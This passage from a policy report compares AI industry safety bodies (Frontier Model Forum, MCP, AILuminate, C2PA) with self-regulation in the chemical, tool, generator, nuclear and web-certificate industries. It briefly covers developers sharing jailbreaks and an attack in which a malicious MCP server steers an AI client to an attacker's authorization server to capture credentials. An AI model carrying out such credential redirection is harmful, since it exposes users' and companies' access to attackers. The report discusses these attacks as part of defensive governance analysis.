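The agreement is useful because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. If Anthropic finds one and tells OpenAI, both can fix it before criminals use it much. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks, security weaknesses and improved safety protocols. The Forum is reporting on its own success, but the claim is plausible because members give up little by sharing and get their rivals' warnings in return.

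But sharing is voluntary, and the announcement doesn't oblige a member to act on what it learns. A developer could hear that a rival's model had a dangerous capability, find the same capability in its own model, and release that model anyway. The Forum announced the agreement without publishing its text, so outsiders can't tell whether a member that hides a serious weakness has broken it.

The Frontier Model Forum takes the same approach to sharing information with governments. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes how a developer might tell an agency about a new capability or early test results. These briefings would be voluntary and possibly informal, and both sides would agree on what is useful to share. The Forum also asks for clearer legal protections to encourage developers to share more, which is sensible because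 a company that warns an agency may worry about lawsuits or leaks. But a developer with bad news has the strongest reason to say nothing, and only a duty to report would change that.

### What the agent standards require

Of the Agentic AI Foundation's founding projects, only MCP sets detailed rules, which cover the messages between an AI application and a server. AGENTS.md gives programmers a common file for their instructions to coding agents but doesn't require any particular contents. Goose is a program rather than a standard. InfoQ (2025) describes it as an assistant that users run on their own machines and can customise with extensions. A safety feature in goose therefore protects the people who run it but places no duty on other developers.

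MCP does include security rules. Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to look up her holiday allowance. The assistant needs access to the personnel database, but only to what she is allowed to see. She logs in to an authorization server, which gives the assistant's client a digital pass, and the client sends this pass to the MCP server in front of the database.

Under the Model Context Protocol, a program that fails to do what it "MUST" do does not conform, while "SHOULD" allows exceptions for a good reason. In the July 2026 revision, the protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes the whole authorization system "OPTIONAL". Programs that use it over the web "SHOULD" follow the specification. The November 2025 version had the same wording, and the 2026 revision kept it while tightening other parts of the system.

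The exemption is reasonable for some servers. Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer and can take a password from its settings, so a full login system would add work without much protection. Others offer only public information. But the exemption is wider than these cases, so a company can put a server with sensitive data on the internet without any authorization and still conform to the protocol.

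The July revision did add firm duties for programs that use authorization. A client must record which authorization server issued its credentials and must not use them with another one (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Otherwise a malicious server could direct the client to an attacker's authorization server, and the client might hand over credentials belonging to the employee's company. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), an article on the Agentic AI Foundation's website, describes a related rule that when a reply names the authorization server that sent it, the client must check the name. Tabata notes that security engineers have known these precautions for years from other login systems.

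These rules apply to the founders' own products, since ChatGPT and Claude both act as MCP clients. They show that rivals can agree on mandatory security rules when the work is modest and everyone gains from safer connections. But the rules govern only how software connects to tools and don't limit what the model may do with those tools.

Compliance with the security rules is also harder to see than compliance with the rest of the protocol. A client that sends a message in the wrong format fails to connect, so its developer soon notices, but a client that skips a security check works normally until someone attacks it. The huge number of MCP servers is therefore good evidence that companies follow the message format, but weak evidence that they follow the security rules.

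### How MLCommons grades a model

MLCommons released AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots, in December 2024. University researchers worked on it with staff from companies including Google, Meta and Microsoft. The test covers 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime and child sexual exploitation to defamation and careless medical advice. It uses about 12,000 secret prompts, and developers can prepare with a similar number of practice prompts.

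A group of AI models checks each answer against written rules on what a chatbot should not provide. MLCommons then compares the share of answers that break the rules with the share for a reference system, which combines the results of two of the safest small models that anyone can download. The table shows the grades for an example in which the reference system breaks the rules in 2% of its answers.

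| Grade | Share of answers that break the rules | If the reference system's share is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference system's share | Below 1% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference system's share | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference system's share | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference system's share | Above 6% |

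Most of the grades therefore depend on the reference system. A model that breaks the rules in 5% of its answers would get "Fair" in this example, but "Good" if the reference system's share were 4%. Only "Excellent" has a fixed limit, which requires fewer than 12 bad answers in 12,000. A model with more than 100 could still earn "Very Good" in the example.

At the launch, no model earned "Excellent", the top grade. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models got "Very Good", as did smaller models from Google and Microsoft. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's largest Llama model got "Good". Staff from several of these companies had helped write the scale, yet their own products fell short of its top grade. That counts against the suspicion that industry will always set a standard it already meets, although the companies lost only some prestige by missing the grade.

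A developer can test its model on the practice prompts, but only MLCommons can give an official grade, because it controls the secret prompts. This makes the grades more reliable than a company's own claims. But MLCommons can't make a founder submit its next model, and it sets no minimum grade for release. The first version also judged only single answers to single messages. It did not measure whether a model could break into a computer network or what an agent would do over several hours, which are the dangers that would be most likely to make a developer delay a frontier model.

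### Provenance labels that viewers did not see

C2PA's format attaches a record called Content Credentials to an image, video or sound file. When an AI model makes a video, the developer's software records facts such as the tool and the date. It also calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content, and signs the record with a digital certificate. A viewer's software can recalculate the hash and check the signature. If someone edits the video, a compatible program adds a new signed record that refers to the old one.

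A forger can't easily change this record without invalidating the signature, but anyone can remove it. A screenshot doesn't include it, and social media platforms often delete it when they compress a file. Most genuine videos have no record either, so its absence gives viewers no reason to be suspicious. The method helps the public only if the company that makes the video attaches the record and the platform that shows the video keeps and displays it.

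The Washington Post tested Content Credentials from video generator to viewer in October 2025. Its journalists made a fake video with OpenAI's Sora, which attaches the credentials, and uploaded it to eight large social platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice that the video was not real, and they had to open the video's description to find it.

One video can't show how often platforms miss such content. Still, the platforms that failed included Facebook and YouTube, whose owners, Meta and Google, had publicly backed the format and sat on C2PA's steering committee. Neither company had broken a rule, because C2PA specifies how software should write and read a record but does not oblige members to show one to their users. OpenAI had attached the record, which makes its product a little easier to identify but does not restrict what people can create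 with it.

Some companies extended their use of the format soon afterwards. In November 2025 TikTok announced an invisible watermark for videos made with its own AI tools or uploaded with Content Credentials, so that its label would survive if someone removed the record. Google began attaching Content Credentials to pictures from a new image generator in its Gemini app. These changes leave more files with a record, but they don't show that the platforms in the Post's test now tell viewers about it.

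A California law signed in the month of the test imposes a firmer duty. From January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data in a widely adopted format and show it to users, and they may not knowingly strip it out. The law builds on the work of bodies such as C2PA, since legislators could hardly have required platforms to read a format that didn't exist. But the state, rather than C2PA, turned the voluntary method into an obligation, more than four years after C2PA was founded.

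### Do shared methods have to come first?

The Frontier Model Forum answers critics by arguing that binding limits need reliable measurements. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) considers limits on the probability or severity of harm, which some older industries use. Such limits are much harder to set for AI because there is little historical data and a model may fail in ways nobody has seen before. Deciding how much risk is acceptable also involves value judgements, which the Forum thinks AI companies should not make alone. It expects these limits to become useful if good methods of estimating risk appear.

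This argument is serious because a pass mark on a poor test could delay a harmless model and approve a dangerous one, and the certificate might make customers less careful. The Frontier Model Forum's publications also show some progress, from explaining red teaming in 2023 to comparing six companies' cyber thresholds in 2026. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a preliminary method for rating cyber jailbreaks, which the Forum added in November 2026 and opened for comment until 21 December.

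In February 2026, two and a half years after its launch, the Forum was still suggesting that it might be useful to agree on what "significant" help with a cyberattack means. Its June 2025 report lists better threat models, tests and safeguards as continuing work, but gives no date or condition for adopting a common threshold. Without either, outsiders can't tell whether the Forum is preparing slowly or putting off the decision indefinitely.

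The other bodies provide a better test because two of them already have a working method. C2PA had a usable format for more than three years before the Post's experiment, yet its members still weren't required to show the record. MLCommons has had an agreed scale since 2024 but has set no minimum grade. This suggests that limits don't follow automatically once the measurements are ready, though neither body had promised to impose such requirements.

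Some limits would not need perfect measurements. Members could agree that when a model crosses a company's own threshold, an outsider must confirm that the safeguards work before release. Each company would keep its own definition of danger but could no longer approve such a model by itself. The outsider would still have to use judgement, as the companies' staff do now.

The Frontier Model Forum itself raised a milder possibility in June 2025. Each developer would commit to safeguards at least as strict as the current industry baseline, and would share enough information about them for others to know what that baseline is. The effect would depend on whose safeguards set the baseline. If five developers screened customers before giving them access to a model's hacking abilities and a sixth did not, the commitment would require screening only if the baseline came from the five, and the sixth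 would then have to change. The Forum presented this as one approach among others, and its February 2026 cyber report did not make it a rule.

| Body | Main output to late 2026 | Kind of rule | Duty on founders | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | 18 issue briefs, five technical reports, an information-sharing agreement | Disclosure; work towards shared testing methods | Meet the conditions of membership; sharing information is voluntary | All six members have published frameworks; only the Forum itself vouches for the sharing |
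| Agentic AI Foundation | MCP, AGENTS.md and goose | Interoperability, with some security rules | None to adopt the projects; clients that use MCP's authorization system must follow its mandatory rules | Wide use of MCP, which does not show that clients make the security checks |
| MLCommons | AILuminate safety grades | Shared testing method | None to submit a model or reach a grade | Official grades for models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI at the 2024 launch |
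| C2PA | A format for signed provenance records | Disclosure, through an interoperable format | None to show the record to users | One of eight platforms told viewers that a video was fake in the Washington Post's test |

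## Have industry bodies in other fields limited their members' products?

The AI standards bodies are young, but other industries have had decades to limit their members' products. Five are useful comparisons because each faced a rule that would have cost its companies money or forced them to change a product: makers of chemicals, table saws and portable generators, operators of nuclear power plants, and issuers of web certificates. The rules went furthest among the nuclear operators and the certificate issuers, each of which answered to a powerful outsider.

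### A chemical code without penalties

In December 1984, a toxic gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the reputation of every chemical company. In the United States, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade group whose roughly 180 members made most of the country's chemicals, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

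The programme consisted of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. It required companies to have certain procedures but did not set the results they had to achieve. A member had to reduce its waste continually, for example, but decided by how much, and could meet the requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but a decade later it had never done so.

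*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 study by the business scholars King and Lenox, tested whether the Responsible Care programme had reduced pollution. It followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Only 130 of the companies took part in the programme in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry that year.

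By this measure, members improved more slowly than non-members. The companies that joined also tended to be larger and better known, and dirtier than others of their size and branch. King and Lenox suggest that some of them joined so that, if they had a leak or a lawsuit, they could point to the code as proof that they had taken care.

The study is better evidence that Responsible Care did not help than that it did harm. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own past, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, but too few companies joined or left after 1990 for this test to detect much. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and non-members, not members, sped up their cuts after 1990. Responsible Care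 may have caused some of that speed-up by drawing the attention of campaigners and regulators to companies outside the programme. If so, the programme helped reduce non-members' emissions, which made members look worse by comparison.

Two 2013 studies by the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger followed plants up to 2001 and tried to correct for the kind of company that joined. Their pollution result was even worse for the industry, with members' plants releasing about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. But they also found that membership reduced accidents by roughly two-thirds. Serious accidents are rare and the corrections depend on debatable assumptions, but the two results make sense together because an explosion wrecks the owner's plant and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. A similar code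 for AI might do more to prevent the theft of a model, which hurts its owner, than to delay a profitable release.

Penalties seem to affect which companies join. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) draws on an earlier comparison of four trade associations' programmes by Lenox and Jennifer Nash. They found that polluting companies joining to look cleaner were less of a problem in forestry, where the association expelled members.

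The chemical association later tightened its programme. By 2002 it had replaced the codes with a new management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with outside verification, as one of its defenders pointed out in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). It later required outside audits of the management system too. King believes his research with Lenox helped bring about the improvement. He writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often on outside checks. The studies of pollution and accidents all end by 2001, so they can't show whether the stricter programme worked better.

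### The saw that stops at a finger

The table saw industry had a steady number of injuries rather than a disaster like Bhopal. In 1999, Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, invented a device that could prevent most of the worst ones. It runs a weak electrical signal through the blade. Skin conducts electricity much better than dry wood, so a touch changes the signal. A spring then drives an aluminium brake into the teeth, which stops the blade in about five thousandths of a second, and the user gets a nick instead of losing a finger. Each activation ruins the brake and usually the blade.

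Gass offered to license the system to the large toolmakers. Ryobi came close to a deal in 2002 but never signed, and none of the others took a licence. Gass and his partners began selling their own saws under the name SawStop in 2004.

SawStop also wanted the brake, or something equally effective, in the industry's voluntary safety standard. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an organisation that tests products and publishes standards, maintained that standard through a technical panel on which toolmakers were well represented. The panel required a better blade guard and a riving knife, but not a system that detects contact with skin. A riving knife is a steel plate behind the blade that stops the wood from closing on it and flying back at the user. These changes were useful, but users have to take the guard off for some cuts, and many don't put it back.

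In 2014 SawStop's parent company, SD3, filed an antitrust suit, *SD3 v. Black & Decker*, against Black & Decker and other toolmakers. It alleged that around a trade association meeting in October 2001, the companies had agreed either not to license SawStop's brake or to license it only as a group. According to SD3, they feared that if one of them sold a safer saw, customers injured by the others' saws could argue in court that ordinary saws were defective. SD3 also accused them of using their votes at UL to keep the brake out of the standard.

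The defendants denied any agreement and said each company had decided independently that the technology was unproven and too expensive. Gass had asked for a royalty of up to 8%, and the brake would make cheap saws more expensive and could go off by mistake in wet wood. Several toolmakers had also formed a joint venture in 2003 to develop their own system. A company could plausibly have refused on its own for these reasons. When the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency for the safety of household goods, proposed a rule in 2017, it estimated that the price of the cheapest saws could more than double.

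No court decided who was right. A judge dismissed the case, and in 2015 a federal appeals court revived the boycott claim but not the claims about UL. The court reasoned that the standard had not kept SawStop off the market, because SawStop could sell saws with a brake whatever UL required of others. In 2018 the same court ruled that SD3 had sued too late. The alleged fear of lawsuits was realistic, since in 2010 a jury had awarded $1.5 million to a man who injured his hand on a Ryobi saw, after his lawyers argued that the saw should have had such a brake.

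The CPSC's proposal would have limited cuts to a depth of 3.5 millimetres when a test probe standing in for a finger moved towards the blade at one metre per second. The agency began work on it in 2011 and withdrew it on 29 September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). According to the notice, the CPSC does not intend to issue a final rule and would need a new proposal to resume. So US law still does not require the brake or an equivalent.

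CPSC leaders justified the withdrawal by arguing that the rule would have given a foreign patent holder a monopoly. A German company had bought SawStop. Any system that passed the rule's test would have complied, but SawStop's patents had limited the alternatives, and SawStop had blocked a rival Bosch saw from the US market in 2017. The objection was weaker by the time of the withdrawal. Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* reports that some of the patents had expired and that SawStop had agreed in February 2024 to share a key remaining one if the rule took effect. The same article describes European saws that use cameras or sensors to detect a hand before it reaches the blade.

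The National Consumers League puts blade-contact injuries at 54,850 a year, including 4,000 amputations, and the cost to society at more than $4 billion (Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for 'undermining table saw safety standards'*). Although the league campaigned for the rule, the scale of the problem was not in serious dispute. For a quarter of a century, the toolmakers had a demonstrated method of preventing the injuries and a standards panel that could have required it. The CPSC's proposal shows that a threat of regulation can last for years without producing a rule or a voluntary substitute.

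### Two standards for the same generator

Portable generators give off carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas without colour or smell, at hundreds of times the rate of a car. People die after running them in garages and basements during power cuts, often without noticing anything wrong. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Portable Generators* (2023) counts at least 1,332 deaths in the United States from 2004 to 2021.

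Makers of portable generators had done little about the carbon monoxide itself until the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) proposed a limit on emissions in November 2016. Their trade group, the Portable Generator Manufacturers' Association (PGMA), began writing its own requirements at about the same time and published them in April 2018 as part of its G300 standard. UL had published a stricter standard, UL 2201, three months earlier. Both standards went through panels of people with different interests, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approved both.

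| | PGMA G300 (2018) | UL 2201 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on carbon monoxide emissions | None | 150 grams an hour |
| Shuts off when the average over 10 minutes reaches | 400 parts per million | 150 parts per million |
| Shuts off at once at | 800 parts per million | 400 parts per million |
| Deaths averted in the CPSC's simulations | 86.6% | 99.99% |
| Deaths remaining, out of 511 | About 69 | Fewer than 1 |

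The death figures come from a model of how gas spreads through buildings. CPSC staff and the National Institute of Standards and Technology reconstructed 511 deaths from 2004 to 2012, and ran about 140,000 simulations with 37 types of house, three detached garages and 28 kinds of weather. They then estimated what would have happened if the generator had met each standard. The CPSC extended the estimates to all 1,332 deaths and calculated that about 184 people would still have died with G300 generators and practically nobody with UL 2201 ones.

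The gap arises because a shutoff sensor measures carbon monoxide close to the machine. If a generator stands outside an open window, the wind can keep the air around it fairly clean while the gas builds up indoors, so the sensor may never trip. A low-emission generator produces much less of the gas. The CPSC warns that its estimates may overstate G300's effectiveness, because generators running outdoors account for 6% of the recorded deaths but only 2% of the simulated ones.

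This case fits Lerner and Tirole's model well, in which companies choose a lenient certifier. Two accredited bodies offered a label for the same hazard, and manufacturers mostly chose the easier one. The CPSC estimated that 30% of generators met G300's shutoff rules in 2022 and only 5% also met UL's emissions limit. PGMA gave a much higher figure for its own members, more than 68% of the generators they shipped by the end of that year. Both figures can be right because many manufacturers don't belong to PGMA, and the wide gap between them shows how little a trade group can do about companies outside it.

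The industry was capable of meeting UL's limit, since one manufacturer told the CPSC that most or all of its models met both standards. The cost also looks modest. The CPSC estimated that its revised proposal, which combined a shutoff with an emissions limit like UL's, would bring benefits of about $273 per generator, or seven times the direct cost, which implies a cost of roughly $40 per generator. PGMA objected that manufacturers could not redesign their products within the proposed 180 days, and that the changes would raise exhaust temperatures from no more than 600°F today to above 1,000°F and could start fires (Power Progress' *Portable gen-set makers concerned about proposed CO rulemaking*). The deadline may well have been unrealistic, but that is a reason to set a later one. The fire risk is a more serious objection, which independent testing could settle.

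US product safety law gave the manufacturers a reason to write a standard but also limited how strict it had to be. If companies have adopted a voluntary standard, the CPSC can impose its own only after finding that the voluntary one is unlikely to reduce the risk enough, or that companies are unlikely to follow it widely. A trade group can therefore avoid a mandatory standard by writing one that reduces the risk enough and that enough companies follow. The CPSC found that G300 failed both tests, but it took years of simulations to reach that finding.

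PGMA tightened its standard after the CPSC made its second proposal in April 2023. The new version, which ANSI approved that December, lowers the shutoff thresholds. PGMA says the shutoff technology prevents 99% of deaths, according to Walls & Ceilings' *ANSI/PGMA G300 Revised Standard Reduces Carbon Monoxide Risks to Avoid Injuries*. That figure covers only generators running indoors with carbon monoxide collecting around them, the conditions in which a shutoff works best.

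Deaths had not fallen by the time of that proposal. They averaged 85 a year from 2017 to 2019, almost 15% more than before, as Consumer Reports (2023) told the CPSC. This is weak evidence about the standards, because they were new then and people keep a generator for many years. But a more recent average is higher, at nearly 100 deaths a year, according to CPSC's *Winter Storm May Knock Out Power* (2026). In November 2026, Consumer Reports also found that the shutoff on one A-iPower generator did not work properly (O'Neill, 2026, *Consumer Reports Just Found A Major Safety Issue With This Inverter Generator*). It took an outside tester to find this fault, though one faulty model can't show how common such failures are.

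The federal generator rule is still pending, 20 years after the CPSC first announced that it was considering one. CPSC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* lists the rule at the final stage, with the release of supporting data planned for May 2026. One of the listed alternatives would require generators to meet either UL 2201 or the 2023 version of G300, so manufacturers could comply with the law by meeting G300, the industry's own, weaker standard. CPSC's *Federal Register Notices* page shows no notices about generators between 20 April and 6 August 2026.

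### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody was injured, but the clean-up took 14 years and cost more than $1 billion. Other operators realised that an accident at any plant would hurt them all, according to Marsh's *5 lessons from the Three Mile Island nuclear accident*. They also had a direct financial reason to care about safety at other plants, because the federal Price-Anderson Act requires every operator to contribute to the compensation if damage from an accident at one plant exceeds that plant's own insurance.

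The utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in the same year, on the recommendation of a panel appointed by President Carter, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities, and scores the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The scores are not public, but the chief executives of the other utilities see them at an annual meeting, which an executive with a poor score must also attend.

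A presidential commission reported in 2011 that INPO's scores influenced operators' insurance premiums, so INPO can raise a bad operator's costs without fining it. The operators own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers nearly all US nuclear utility property (Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024)). The law doesn't require plants to join INPO, but Devanney, an engineer who writes a blog in favour of nuclear power, argues that a plant that didn't would find it almost impossible to get insurance. He also regards INPO's inspectors as far more competent than the government's.

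INPO can also report a plant to the government. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licenses every reactor and can shut it down. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote the standard study of INPO, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and the NRC then inspected the plant and in one case ordered it to close.

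Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, shows how much INPO's influence depended on the NRC's power to shut reactors down. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators slept in the control room. With the utility losing money every day, INPO's president told it that it needed new leadership, and its top executives left the following year.

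American reactors now run far more reliably than they did in 1980. Their output rose from a little under 60% of the maximum possible to about 90% by the 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. Rees gives INPO a good deal of the credit, but every operator belonged to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years. INPO and the NRC also both inspected the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for years without catching the growing acid damage to the lid of its reactor vessel. When workers found the damage in 2002, the acid had eaten a hole the size of a football, and only a thin steel lining was holding in the coolant.

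The utilities had an advantage over frontier developers because they hardly competed for most of INPO's history. Each usually had a monopoly in its own region, and state regulators let it recover its approved costs from customers. A utility could therefore spend money on safety without losing customers to the others, and it had no commercial reason to hide a good safety method from them. It lost revenue when it shut down a reactor for repairs, but no rival used the time to launch a better one. In terms of the two-developer game, a utility gained almost nothing by breaking an agreement.

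The commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended in 2011 that offshore drilling have a body like the nuclear industry's INPO. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, insisted that such a body would supplement strong federal regulation. The commission also advised the industry to keep the body separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for oil companies, but the institute set up the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation. Oil companies compete for leases and contracts, and they were more willing to copy INPO's inspections than its independence.

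### Web certificates and the power of the browser

Certificate issuers compete hard for customers, but they voted to shorten the lifetime of the certificates they issue. A certificate is a small signed file that proves to a browser that it has reached the real website for an address. The issuers, called certification authorities, check that an applicant controls the address before issuing one. Someone who steals a certificate's secret key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires, because browsers don't reliably notice when an issuer has cancelled it. A shorter lifetime limits the damage but requires more frequent renewals. When a company forgets to renew, its site stops working and it complains to the issuer.

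Browser makers and certificate issuers founded the CA/Browser Forum in 2005, at first to agree on a more thorough identity check. The Forum's rules now cover every publicly trusted web certificate. A proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the issuers and more than half of the browser makers, not counting abstentions (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot 193*, 2017).

When the choice was left to them, most certificate issuers voted against Google's February 2017 proposal to cut the maximum certificate lifetime from 39 months to 398 days. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 185* (2017) records 24 issuers against and one in favour. The one in favour, Let's Encrypt, is a non-profit that gives away certificates valid for only 90 days, so the limit would not have affected it. The browser makers split, with Google and Mozilla in favour and Microsoft and the Chinese company Qihoo 360 against. A month later the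 members settled on 825 days. The browser makers tried again in 2019, and issuers voted 20 to 11 against (CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019)).

In February 2020 Apple announced, without waiting for the Forum, that its Safari browser would reject any certificate issued from September of that year with a lifetime of more than 398 days. Google and Mozilla adopted the same limit. An issuer could still sell a two-year certificate, but nobody would buy it, because visitors to the customer's site would see a security warning. That summer the Forum, which had voted the limit down less than a year before, wrote 398 days into its own rules.

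The issuers had good reason to take such announcements seriously, because each browser maker keeps a list of the issuers it trusts, and removal from the list ends an issuer's business in web certificates. Google had forced out Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, over careless checks, and Symantec sold its certificate business in 2017. In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, which sold its certificate business a few months later.

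In January 2025 Apple proposed a much shorter limit, according to the security consultancy Encryption Consulting. The vote closed on 11 April. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) lists 25 issuers in favour, none against and five abstaining, and all four browser makers that voted were in favour. The limit falls in three steps:

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
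| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

A website will then have to renew its certificate more than eight times as often as under the 398-day limit. The issuer will also have to check more often that the customer controls the address, because it may reuse an earlier check for only 10 days instead of 398 (Wilson, 2025, *Voting Period Begins*). The first step took effect on schedule (Hicks, *47-Day TLS Certificates*).

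At least six issuers that had voted no in 2019, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, voted yes in 2025. Pressure is probably the main reason, since they knew from 2020 that a browser maker could impose a limit without them. Two other changes contributed. Two opponents, Camerfirma and TrustCor, no longer had a say because browser makers had stopped trusting them. The limit had also become easier to accept, because software could now renew certificates automatically and many issuers sold that software, along with subscriptions that cover any number of renewals. *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days*, an article by Davidson (2025) for the issuer DigiCert, calls the ballot long debated and "hotly contested". The ballot went through several versions to address objections from issuers and their customers.

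The Taiwanese issuer TWCA abstained, and Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* reprints its reasons. TWCA agreed that shorter lifetimes reduce risk but thought that cutting them from 100 days to 47 was too drastic. It argued that nobody could show how dangerous a 100-day certificate was, and that websites that failed to automate their renewals might give up encryption altogether. TWCA has a point, because the votes and dates are on record but there is no comparable measurement of how many attacks the shorter lifetimes prevent. An outsider that can make an industry adopt good rules can also make it adopt rules whose benefits nobody has demonstrated.

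### What separates the cases

| Case | What prompted action | Who founded the body | What the rule cost members | Who enforced it | What the evidence measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | The Bhopal disaster and falling public trust | Chemical companies | As much or as little as each chose | Nobody, before outside audits | Members cut emissions more slowly than others; a later study found fewer accidents |
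| Table saws | An outsider's invention | UL wrote the standard, with toolmakers on its panel | A brake would have meant royalties and dearer saws; better guards cost less | Nobody required the brake | An advocacy group's estimate of 54,850 injuries a year |
| Generators | A proposed federal limit | Manufacturers (G300); UL (2201) | Roughly $40 a machine for the CPSC's stricter proposal | Nobody; both standards are voluntary | Simulated deaths averted: 86.6% (G300), 99.99% (UL 2201) |
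| Nuclear power | The Three Mile Island accident | Utilities | Inspections, repairs and higher premiums for poor scores | INPO, the insurer and the NRC | More reliable plants, with no comparison group |
| Web certificates | Pressure from browser makers | Issuers and browser makers | More frequent renewals and checks | Browser makers | Votes and lifetimes, but not attacks prevented |

The clearest difference between the cases is whether an outsider could penalise a company that ignored the rule. The NRC could close a reactor, and a browser maker could make a certificate worthless. FINRA has the same advantage because the SEC backs it. The chemical association's only penalty was expulsion, which it didn't use. The toolmakers and generator makers faced a federal agency that spent over a decade on each rule without finishing either.

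It helped that the nuclear operators did not compete with each other, but limits on certificate issuers worked even though the issuers do compete. Browser makers applied each limit to every issuer on the same day, so an issuer that complied did not lose customers to one that refused. Breaches were also impossible to hide, because the expiry date is in the certificate and the browser reads it automatically. By contrast, a safety constraint under the reported plan for SAFA would not bind every developer, and breaches before release would be hard to see.

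Whether industry bodies limited their members' products also depended on who suffered from a failure. A nuclear accident would cost the other operators money, and an explosion destroys a chemical company's own plant. The victims of a saw or a generator are customers, who can at least sue, but people who breathe a factory's emissions may never find out which company to blame. Concern for a shared reputation was not enough to protect them, since it led the chemical industry to a programme whose members cut their pollution no faster than other companies. A frontier model could also harm people who have no connection to its developer.

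In the five cases, no body run by direct competitors kept a member's product off the market by its own authority. INPO could not close a plant without the NRC, and the issuers' votes in the CA/Browser Forum followed what browser makers had already shown they could do alone. That is discouraging for a SAFA without a government backstop, but five cases can't show that such a body could never limit its members' products. These cases are famous and were chosen because they left lawsuits, federal dockets and published votes. A trade body that quietly persuaded its members to drop a dangerous product would leave less evidence. Other cases, such as the car makers' emissions agreements, might support a different conclusion. King and Lenox expressed the same reservation about their own study, which covered thousands of plants but only one programme.

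The cases also differ in too many ways to show which condition made self-regulation work. The US nuclear industry had few operators, little competition, a shared insurer and a strong regulator, and researchers can't isolate the effect of any one of them. The evidence is weakest for the bodies that look strongest. Researchers could compare chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care, but they have no such comparison for INPO, which every US nuclear operator joined, or for the CA/Browser Forum, whose rules every trusted certificate issuer must follow. Those two bodies clearly got their members to comply, but how much this improved safety is largely a matter of judgement.

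## Is a safety agreement among rivals lawful, and could it shut out competitors?

Competition law can stop rivals from agreeing to hold back a safety improvement so that none of them has to pay for it. It can also stop them from agreeing to sell less, or from setting rules that smaller companies can't meet, and giving safety as the reason. Under existing US law, SAFA's founders face more legal risk the more firmly a rule binds them. A shared test is probably lawful, a common threshold for release is uncertain, and a mutual promise to pause development carries a serious legal risk.

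### Car makers that agreed not to compete on clean exhausts

By the early 1950s, scientists had traced much of Los Angeles's smog to car exhausts. The American car makers responded through their trade group, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, with a joint research programme, and in 1955 they agreed to share their patents on pollution controls without royalties. This apparently exemplary cooperation meant that a company would gain little from inventing a better device, because its rivals could use it too.

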